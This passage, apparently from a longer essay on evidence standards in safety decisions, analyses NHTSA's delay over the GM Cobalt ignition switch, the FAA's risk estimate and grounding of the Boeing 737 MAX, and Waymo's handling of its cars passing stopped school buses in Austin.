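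GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007, five months before the panel met. The file also included data from the car's crash recorder, which showed the key in "accessory". Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither noted the trooper's explanation. One, an air-bag investigator, noted the key position but attributed the failure to the long delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's crash team had already found the key in "accessory" after a fatal Cobalt crash in Maryland in 2005.

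NHTSA had also commissioned its own study of the Wisconsin crash, the Indiana University Transportation Research Center's *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007). Accounts differ on what the panel could have learned from it. The crash team told the auditors that it had submitted the report to the defects office in April 2007, but the defects office said nobody there had reviewed it. The auditors say the report listed movement of the switch as one possible cause. According to Friedman, the preliminary version listed the trees yielding on impact as the more likely cause, and the final version, which listed both causes without ranking them, came only in 2008. The cover gives a submission date of April 2007 and a revision date of March 2008.

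The panel asked for monitoring, particularly of air bags that failed in crashes on the road. In April 2009 an oncoming vehicle hit a Cobalt in Pennsylvania. The air bags did not inflate, and the recorder again showed "accessory". Two employees read the crash team's findings in February 2010, the month the screener was reconsidering the proposal, but neither passed them on. One told the auditors that screening was not his responsibility, and the other said he would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control.

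The Cobalt's air bags would not inflate unless the key was in "run", a design that was apparently unusual, according to National Law Review. Even officials who noticed the key position didn't think it mattered, because they believed that air bags stored enough energy to inflate for up to 60 seconds after a car lost power, as earlier systems had done. Friedman says NHTSA later found GM service literature supporting this belief.

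This misunderstanding probably did more to prevent an investigation than the peer comparison did. If the panel had known how the air bags worked, two fatal crashes with the key in "accessory" would have been a strong reason to investigate, whatever the complaint rate. The switch may not explain every failure, though. GM's presentation covers 22 crashes with a recorded key position, and in eight of them the key was still in "run".

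### What GM knew

GM's engineers could tell that the switch was weak without crash statistics. At the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, members cited company documents showing that GM had approved the switch in 2002 although it failed GM's specification. Engineers considered fixes in 2004 and 2005, but the company concluded that none was "an acceptable business case". One fix would have added 57 cents to the price of the part. When drivers reported stalling, a GM spokesman said that the car was "still controllable", and the company told dealers to suggest lighter key rings.

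In 2006 GM approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which later misled its investigators. Nearly all the air-bag failures were in cars from model years 2005 to 2007, which was hard to explain if newer cars had the same switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) summarizes an inquiry commissioned by GM. It reports that after GM's outside lawyers warned in 2011 of costly verdicts, an engineer looked into the failures but discounted the switch as the cause. The investigation stalled for two years. Then an expert for a law firm with a case against GM X-rayed switches from two model years and found that they were different. GM's recall committee still waited several months, because nobody had immediately told its members about the deaths.

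Once GM understood the mechanism, it acted on few cases. *2003-2007 Ion, HHR, Solstice, Sky, Opel GT, G2X Ignition Switch* (2014), a GM paper on extending the recall to another 840,153 vehicles, lists six allegations of air-bag failure. GM was also under public pressure by then, so it may have had reasons to act besides the mechanism.

Friedman argues that NHTSA would probably have acted differently if it had known about the changed switch and GM's discussions with its air-bag suppliers. NHTSA later accused GM of hindering its efforts "every step of the way", according to Fox Business' *House Report*. The complaint about the part number seems fair. But when a congressman asked Friedman whether NHTSA had ever asked GM why its air bags might fail to inflate, he had no record of it. He explained that NHTSA typically asks manufacturers such questions after it opens an investigation. The panel's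 refusal to open one therefore made NHTSA less likely to get the evidence it lacked.

### A high bar for a cheap step

An investigation costs far less than a recall. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), GM's paper for the first recall, puts the cost of repairing 778,563 cars at $41.3 million. An investigation would have taken some staff time and required GM to answer questions. By the cost rule, if a needless investigation does one-hundredth as much harm as a missed flaw, officials should investigate once the probability of a flaw passes about 1%.

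NHTSA had only 16 investigators in 2014, however, so opening one investigation could mean neglecting another. Friedman testified that about half of the proposals that reached the panel became investigations. But he said that NHTSA had sometimes investigated after a single incident, when the defect was clear. Claybrook argues that the agency had more relevant information about the Cobalt than about many cars it did investigate.

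The auditors found that NHTSA officials disagreed about how much evidence an investigation required. The officials considered how often a problem occurred, how severe it was and whether anyone had identified a defective part or root cause. The chief of the screening division wanted all three before a screener proposed an investigation. The director of the defects office did not think a root cause was necessary and preferred screeners to focus on the safety consequences. Two investigative chiefs thought a pattern of safety concerns mattered more than a root cause.

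NHTSA's lawyers said that to force a recall, the agency had to show severity, plus either frequency or a root cause. The division chief's rule therefore required more evidence to propose an investigation than the lawyers thought necessary to compel a recall. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, calls the chief's rule incorrect and cites defect cases that NHTSA has fought in court. The auditors recorded these opinions in 2014 and 2015, so the opinions may not explain the decision in 2007, when the screening division proposed an investigation without having found the root cause.

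The office also worried about opening investigations that did not end in recalls. One investigative chief told the auditors that NHTSA could lose credibility with manufacturers if it did so repeatedly. In 2011 and 2012, about 70% of its investigations led to recalls. This high rate suggests that officials may have been rejecting many weaker but worthwhile cases, although it doesn't show how promising those cases were. In 2013, officials declined to investigate headlamp failures despite about 400 complaints, partly because they doubted that a recall would follow. Screeners said that once officials had rejected a proposal, reopening it took more and more incidents.

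### How much of the delay was statistical

The auditors wanted NHTSA to improve its statistical analysis, not to rely on it less. Its analysts ran several tests on the early warning data but had not consistently established what results to expect without a defect, so they could not tell a significant result from random variation. The staff who interpreted the results had no statistical training, and one test gave different answers when they reran it on the same data. From 2012, GM sent most of its documents in a file format that NHTSA's software could not read, so staff missed 12 of 13 reports on Cobalts that the auditors thought might involve the switch.

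The auditors recommended that NHTSA determine which test scores were statistically significant, check its methods on data not used to develop them, and have outside experts review those methods regularly. They also asked for clear guidance on how much evidence an investigation required, and for greater use of individual crash reports.

Six years and three months passed between the panel's refusal and the first recall. The demand for a trend contributed to the refusal in 2007, led the screener to drop the proposal in 2010 and recurred in the reviews of 2012 and 2013. But officials also misunderstood the air bags, left nobody in charge of monitoring and failed to share crash reports. GM had known since before the cars went on sale that the switch was weak. These causes overlapped, so nobody can say how many months each added. An investigation opened in 2007 would also have taken time and might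 not have led to a recall.

With so few crashes, a proper significance test might have found nothing in 2007 either, but it would at least have shown the panel how little a result close to the average could rule out. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It also said that its crash investigators now attend every panel meeting, and that it will notify manufacturers when a possible defect could be very severe but there is too little evidence to open an investigation.

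## Boeing 737 MAX: flying on while the software was being fixed

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft in the United States, estimated how many more might crash, whereas NHTSA never estimated how many people might die if it left the Cobalt alone. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing repaired the software. A second MAX crashed less than five months later, and the FAA then took three more days to ground the fleet. Of the two delays, only the three-day one came from a demand for more evidence.

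### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its nose tend to rise at a steep angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the aim was to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

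MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down needlessly. Boeing's slides from a November 2018 safety review, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) published in a hearing record, describe what happened next. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could override it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. If they did not fully undo each movement, the stabilizer could eventually overpower the column. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

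On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. Another crew had also struggled with MCAS on the same aircraft the day before, but landed safely.

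### A warning that left out the software

On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine warning signs appeared. The directive did not mention MCAS. Most MAX pilots had never heard of the system, because the FAA had agreed in 2016 to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual.

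The engineers' draft mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in August 2019, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency, when they needed to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not diagnose the software. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. She also criticized the FAA for not requiring training. Many airlines asked for information, and Boeing described MCAS to them three days after the directive.

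The FAA issued the directive as an interim measure, having already decided that the permanent correction would be a redesign of MCAS. Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that "we really didn't know" the root cause when the FAA assessed the risk. He later wrote that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. Indonesian investigators took a year to complete their report, so some uncertainty about the full chain of events was reasonable. But the FAA knew enough about the mechanism to order a correction, and was not waiting for a pattern of crashes.

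### The risk until the fix arrived

FAA engineers completed a risk analysis on December 3. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). For a fault like this one, the formula in the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* amounts to:

expected fatal crashes = failures per flight hour × hours flown per aircraft per day × days × number of aircraft × chance that a failure causes a crash

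The full version also multiplies by the proportion of people on board who would die, which the engineers assumed to be 100%. They assumed that even after the directive, 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a faulty MCAS activation. With these assumptions, if Boeing never repaired the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15.4 crashes over its lifetime, killing 2,921 people.

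The FAA expected a fix for MCAS by July 2019, so its decision depended on the risk until then. The 15 crashes that its critics often cite are an estimate for leaving MCAS unrepaired. The agency's guideline allowed up to 0.02 expected fatal crashes during a correction, roughly a 2% chance of one. The form that went to the FAA's review board on December 11 described the risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations".

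One can roughly reconstruct the interim risk from these figures. The House Transportation Committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) gives 30 to 45. Both may be right, because if each aircraft flies for 30 years and Boeing builds them over 15, the last one retires 45 years after production begins. The calculation here uses 30 because, under the current draft of the FAA's handbook, analysts who count every aircraft should multiply by the average time each one flies.

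On that basis, 4,800 aircraft fly for 144,000 aircraft-years in total, with one crash per 9,350. The FAA assumed that 300 aircraft would fly for 200 days before the fix, according to Grams luftfartsblogg's *MAX Oppdatering* (2019), a Norwegian blog's repost of a Forbes article. That is 164 aircraft-years, or 0.018 expected crashes, which is just within the guideline. The result rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail:

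| Crews who respond wrongly | Expected crashes before the fix (30-year lifetime) | Chance of at least one crash (30-year lifetime) | Chance of at least one crash (45-year lifetime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.018 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.09 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 16% | 11% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.44 | 36% | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.88 | 58% | 44% |

The FAA had almost no margin for error. With a 30-year lifetime, the risk exceeds the guideline if more than 1 crew in 88 fails. With a 45-year lifetime, the threshold is 1 in 59. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the total to 387. With that many aircraft flying for 200 days, the risk would exceed the guideline even if only 1 crew in 100 failed.

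If 1 malfunction in 100 causes a crash, 0.018 expected crashes imply about 1.8 malfunctions. By the FAA's figures, then, MCAS would probably misfire once or twice more before Boeing repaired it, and the pilots would have to save the aircraft.

### One crew in a hundred

It is unclear how the FAA arrived at 1 in 100. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, describes how Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, chose the same figure in a different case. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would fail to handle a particular fault, got wildly different answers, and settled on an average of 1 in 100, which seemed reasonable from his own experience. Jones said that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

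The FAA had little evidence that 99 crews in 100 would cope. Two Lion Air crews had faced the malfunction, and one had crashed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure in two is consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 99%. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had not measured how much better.

Boeing had more worrying evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it could find no record of telling the FAA about this test, so the agency may not have known about it.

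The FAA had other reasons to doubt the figure. Boeing's November slides listed effects of a bad sensor that could make it harder for the crew to respond, including heavier controls and a false stall warning that shakes the control column. On December 17, six days after the review board met, Boeing told the FAA that it had treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than a single one when it designed the MAX. It had also changed MCAS during flight testing without redoing its analysis of possible failures. The agency could have revised its estimate after that meeting, but in February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

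Simulator trials could have tested the assumption that pilots could keep the aircraft safe. By the rule of three, about 300 crews in a row would have had to respond correctly to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% would fail. That would have taken a lot of simulator time, but even a trial with 30 crews would probably have exposed a serious problem. If a quarter of crews could not cope, the chance that all 30 would succeed is about 1 in 5,600. Requiring statistical confidence in the pilots' ability to keep the aircraft safe might therefore have led to an earlier grounding.

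Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, argues that the FAA's lifetime forecast was too low by a factor of at least 24. Two MAX aircraft had crashed in about two years, while the fleet averaged about 200 aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 4,800 would have 24 crashes a year. But Barnett's calculation includes the second crash, which had not happened when the FAA made its forecast, and it assumes no benefit from the directive. The FAA's estimate of how often MCAS would misfire may have been fairly accurate. Its figures imply about one malfunction between the directive and the second crash, and there was one. The FAA's estimate of how crews would respond looks much less accurate, although one more crash is not enough to establish the true rate.

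An FAA spokesman said that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they are conservative. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, said that cockpit design had always relied on pilots to intervene. Boeing's analysis matched the FAA's. But Dickson said in December 2019 that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have grounded the MAX after the first crash.

The FAA had accepted that MCAS was dangerous and had ordered a correction, so none of this delay came from a demand for proof of the danger. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it thought the remaining risk was small, a judgment that depended on an assumption nobody had adequately tested. Besides grounding the aircraft, it could have told pilots about MCAS by name, required simulator training or stopped new deliveries.

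The timetable was optimistic too. In November 2018 a Boeing official told pilots at American Airlines that the software might be ready in about six weeks. The FAA did not approve the redesigned aircraft until November 2020, although the second crash probably made its review much more thorough.

### Outside reviews of the FAA's method

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM after the crashes. A National Academies committee carried it out in 2022 and made 13 recommendations, although the FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with it. The committee called for guidance on accounting for uncertain inputs, an effort to measure crew performance, and independent review of analyses after serious incidents. It also found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no regular training in it.

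According to HSToday, a security news site, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the FAA had followed its procedures, but that those procedures were more than a decade old, left a lot to engineers' judgment, and lacked data on how pilots respond to unusual situations. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

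The draft handbook now recommends that engineers recalculate the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, and specifically mentions human reliability. It also advises against deliberately inflating risks, which fits poorly with the spokesman's claim that the analyses are conservative. The problem may still not be solved. Accident investigators looking into smoke from MAX engines complained that the FAA's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

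### Three days in March

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The next day the FAA told other countries' regulators that it did not yet have the data to draw conclusions. By March 12 China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review of the aircraft's record showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave it "no basis" to order a grounding.

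According to AP (2023), the inspector general found that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX because the two crashes looked similar. On March 12, one of them drafted a risk estimate that was more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An FAA official noted that it suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Because detailed flight data was lacking, the engineer never finished the analysis and managers did not review it. In 2019, however, the FAA had told FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that it completed an analysis on March 12 that supported the grounding.

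A statistical test would have given the FAA a basis for acting. According to Dow Jones, the MAX had had about two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737 model. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of at least two crashes in its first million flights would have been about 0.5%. If it had matched the 2018 average for all Western-built airliners, about one fatal crash per three million flights, the chance would have been 4.5%. Both figures are below the conventional 5% threshold, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the FAA monitors many types of aircraft at once. However, the first crash had already exposed a dangerous fault that Boeing had not yet repaired, and anyone worried about coincidence had to take that into account.

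The FAA was waiting for evidence that the two crashes had the same cause. INFORMS (2019), the professional society for operations research, published a commentary questioning whether this was careful reasoning. If two aircraft of a new type crashed on their first day in service, nobody would ask for more data before grounding the rest. If thousands had flown safely for years, a single unexplained crash would not justify grounding them. According to the commentary, the MAX was much closer to the first case.

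The FAA said it wanted better data before making a decision, and the inspector general found emails that supported this account. According to the inspector general's explanation, quoted by the aviation news site AVweb, the FAA received preliminary flight data on March 11, but they were too crude to compare with the detailed records from Lion Air. Officials were also receiving information about the aircraft's configuration, which suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. MCAS works only when the wing flaps are up, so if the flaps had been down, something else must have caused the crash.

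On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths side by side. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the flaps had been up. Bahrami went straight to Elwell and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA grounded it at 3 p.m.

The engineer's estimate gives a rough idea of the risk of waiting. A 25% chance of an accident in 60 days is about 0.5% a day, or 1.4% over three days if the whole world fleet had kept flying. US airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft, so their share of the three-day risk was less than 0.3%. At about 0.5% a day, the risk for the whole fleet would have reached the FAA's 2% allowance in just over four days. This fits another remark Shepardson, a journalist, quotes from the inspector general's report, that there were only "a matter of days" to put a fix in place.

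No MAX crashed during those three days. The FAA's caution was still hard to justify, because it could have lifted a grounding within days if the second crash turned out to have another cause. By the cost rule, such a short interruption did not require proof that MCAS was responsible. But nearly all the harm came from the earlier decision, since grounding every MAX on March 10, as soon as the FAA heard about the Ethiopian crash, would not have saved the 157 people on board.

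### A grounding within hours

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a larger version of the MAX, after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model "within hours" (FAA, 2024), before finding out whether they had the same fault.

The agency then collected and studied data from 40 inspections while the aircraft were on the ground. After its review board approved the plan, the agency published instructions on January 24 for returning the aircraft to service. Mechanics had to examine the panels and the bolts and fittings that held them, tighten the fasteners and repair any damage. Each aircraft could fly again as soon as it passed.

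This decision was easier than the one in 2018. The missing panel showed which part had failed, and mechanics could inspect that part on every other aircraft, whereas nobody could check in advance how the next crew would respond to MCAS. The FAA had also faced years of criticism for acting too slowly in 2019, so one quick grounding doesn't show that it now requires less evidence in harder cases.

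## Waymo and school buses: a repeated violation against a good overall record

The FAA grounded the 737-9 within hours, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, kept its cars on the road in late 2025 after they had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Waymo patched the software within weeks, without waiting for an injury. But it refused to suspend service during school hours while the patch was still unproven, and it defended its cars partly by saying they injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

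### From a viral video to a patch

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has extended its "stop arm", a folding stop sign on its side. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus had blocked a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

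NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of that single incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that there had very probably been similar incidents. Officials did not wait for a trend, whereas their predecessors had in the Cobalt case.

They were right about the other incidents. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses record vehicles that pass illegally, and the school district reviewed its footage after the Atlanta video appeared. No bus driver had reported a Waymo for this, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late October the district had counted 12 violations, and it asked Waymo to pay its fines and fix the problem.

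Waymo was already working on the problem. The company's chronology, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known event to September 22. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses at a rising rate and found a root cause. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September had changed how they predicted the behavior of other vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. On October 30, a safety committee ordered a patch outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17.

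Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last patched car. The committee also asked for an analysis of the behavior's relative danger, but it ordered the patch without waiting for it. Statistics probably sped up this part of the correction, since the engineers found the fault while investigating the rising rate.

### The refusal to pause

On November 20, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo again. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could "guarantee" that they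 would obey the law.

Those five violations did not show that the patch had failed. The last of the 19 violations happened on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not have the patch until November 17. A violation on December 1 was stronger evidence of failure. District police said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

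In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office had also asked whether Waymo would pause operations during the hours the district had named and whether it planned a recall. The district repeated its request for a pause on December 4. A district spokesperson told Community Impact, a Texas news outlet, that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment".

Waymo had good reasons to resist the pause. It had found and removed a mechanism behind the violations. Its cars had hit nobody in these incidents, and the systems that detect and avoid pedestrians had kept working. The company believed that its cars had done better than human drivers around school buses since November 17, and it said that overall they had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The district's cameras had caught other drivers more than 7,000 times, so Waymo accounted for only about 1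 in 300 violations. The pause would have covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

The district could reply that the law gives drivers no discretion here, and that anyone could see the cars breaking it. Human drivers also tend to learn from a fine. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, an assistant police chief says that about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars, however, continued to receive fines. A pause would cost the company some fares for a limited time, whereas the children could not avoid the risk.

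Koopman, who has worked on automated-vehicle safety for about 30 years, makes a more general version of the district's argument in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each situation, so good driving elsewhere does not excuse passing school buses, just as a motorist could not contest a ticket by pointing out that no child had been hit yet. Koopman also suggests narrower measures than the district's. Waymo could route its cars away from scheduled bus stops, treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or put human safety drivers in the cars during school hours.

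Neither side asked for statistical significance, but Waymo kept operating its cars until someone could persuade it to stop. This left the burden of proof on the district, which did not know how often the cars encountered school buses. The district's condition was no more reasonable as a standard of proof, because no amount of testing can guarantee that a car will never make a mistake.

### The recall and the violations after it

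On December 2 Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the November patch, so the recall did not change how they drove, and any delay in filing it put no one at additional risk.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A test that short can reveal only frequent failures. If a patched car still passed 1 bus in 100, it would have about a 61% chance of making no mistakes in 50 staged encounters. Waymo's cars then illegally passed Austin buses on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, bringing the district's total to 24.

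Education Week (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, opened an inquiry on January 23. On the same day, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation into that collision.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the violation of January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then messaged a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to ask whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB mentions another Waymo incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

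The November patch was not designed to prevent a remote assistant's mistake. It may also have left other causes in place, because the root cause Waymo found seems real but is probably not the only one. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, while the district recorded 19 violations that autumn. Koopman also points out that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed, which does not fit Waymo's account of a car that waits and then moves on.

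### Better than human drivers around buses?

Koopman makes a rough comparison. Austin had about 200 Waymos, so 24 violations is 12 for every 100 cars. For human drivers the figure is about 1 for every 100.

However, a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures show about 2,000 Waymo vehicles driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, while an average American car covers roughly 230. Per mile, Waymo's cars were therefore nearly three times as likely as other cars to pass a stopped school bus, rather than 12 times.

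Miles are a poor measure as well, because cars that work mostly downtown or late at night seldom meet a school bus. On December 3, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for a better one, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, analysts could calculate the share of encounters that ended in a violation. To compare that share with the one for human drivers, they would also need to know how many human drivers stop, but the district reports only those who do not.

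Waymo may have had such figures when it said in early December that its cars were now better than human drivers in this respect. But its statement did not include them, and it had finished patching its cars less than three weeks earlier.

### How many clean weeks would be enough

The district's 19 violations took about 12 and a half weeks, or 1.5 a week. By the rule of three, a clean run of w weeks rules out any rate above 3/w with 95% confidence, so two clean weeks would show that the patch had some effect. The longer runs below show what it would take to support stronger claims, using the per-mile estimate above for human drivers:

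| What Waymo wants to show | Highest acceptable rate in Austin | Clean school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The patch had some effect | 1.5 a week | 2 |
| The patch removed at least half of the problem | 0.75 a week | 4 |
| The cars are better than human drivers | About 0.5 a week | 6 |
| The patch removed at least nine-tenths of the problem | 0.15 a week | 20 |
| The cars pass no more than one bus in a 36-week school year | 0.028 a week | 108 |

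Waymo did not meet even the easiest of these tests, because its cars never completed two weeks of school that winter without a violation. The first violation after the company finished installing the patch came exactly two weeks later, on December 1, but schools had closed for Thanksgiving during that time. The next three violations came after gaps of ten days, two days and six days. Soon after the winter holiday, the cars passed buses again on January 12 and 14.

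The patch may still have helped. There were roughly five and a half weeks of school between November 17 and January 14, excluding holidays. At the old rate, there would have been about eight violations in that time, and there were six. If the rate had not changed, the chance of six or fewer would be about 30%. At the 95% confidence level, six violations are compatible with anything from a fall of almost three-quarters in the rate to a rise of more than half. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement", and that may have been true. But the violation on December 1 had already shown that patched cars could still pass a bus.

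NHTSA was still examining the patch a year later. On November 6, 2026, it opened a recall query (a review of whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the patch, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The majority of incidents coming after the patch is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the year after the patch had about 35 weeks of school, against 13 in the autumn before it. If NHTSA's list covers that whole period, about three-quarters of the incidents would have come after the patch even if it had changed nothing. A bare majority would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Outsiders cannot tell which share is closer to the truth because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus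 Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That would be about 20 weeks of school, long enough to show that the rate in Austin had fallen by at least 90%. But many school buses have no cameras, so some violations may have gone uncited. Waymo may also have changed its software again after the winter, in which case the improvement would be weak evidence about the patch that NHTSA is reviewing.

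### What an overall crash rate leaves out

Both outside research and Waymo's own analysis show that its overall safety record is good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) summarizes Waymo's analysis of about 271 million miles, which found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%.

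Averages like these combine cities with different results. The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that the result was different again in Austin.

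They hide differences between situations even more easily. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or 71 a year for a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 390 over the same distance. If the cars' behavior around buses caused one of them to hit a child every year, the total would rise to 72, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 81.7%. Nobody looking at the overall rate would notice. As with the delivery robots and people with canes, the record is therefore almost no evidence about whether the cars were safe around school buses.

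### When the overall record does matter

If a correction takes the cars off the road, their passengers have to travel some other way, perhaps in more dangerous cars. Waymo's overall safety record then helps to estimate any added risk.

As a rough estimate, Austin's 200 Waymos would drive about 200,000 miles a week. If 30% of those miles fell within the hours the district named, and human drivers took over all of them, there would be about 0.19 more injury crashes a week on Waymo's figures, or one every five weeks. The cars were passing about one bus a week, so the pause would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if at least one violation in five injured someone. If the risk were that high, the chance of 24 violations without an injury would be about 0.5%.

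These assumptions favor Waymo. They rely on the company's own estimate of its advantage, which may not apply in Austin, and they assume that nobody takes a bus or stays at home instead. The calculation also treats a passenger's bruise as equal to a child's death. If hitting a child is 20 times as bad as an average injury crash, the pause becomes worthwhile when one violation in 100 leads to such a collision, and 24 harmless violations cannot rule out that rate. The true rate is probably lower, at least for human drivers. NHTSA counts 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023, while a single district's cameras catch thousands of illegal passes a year.

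The full pause was therefore a doubtful way to reduce injuries, even though the district was right that the cars were still breaking the law. But this reasoning is not an argument against narrower measures. Waymo could have routed its cars away from bus stops, or told its remote assistants to keep a car waiting beside any stopped school bus, and most passengers could still have ridden in a Waymo. These measures would have disrupted little service, so under the cost rule they required little evidence, and the December violations were enough.

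### Restrictions without a crash

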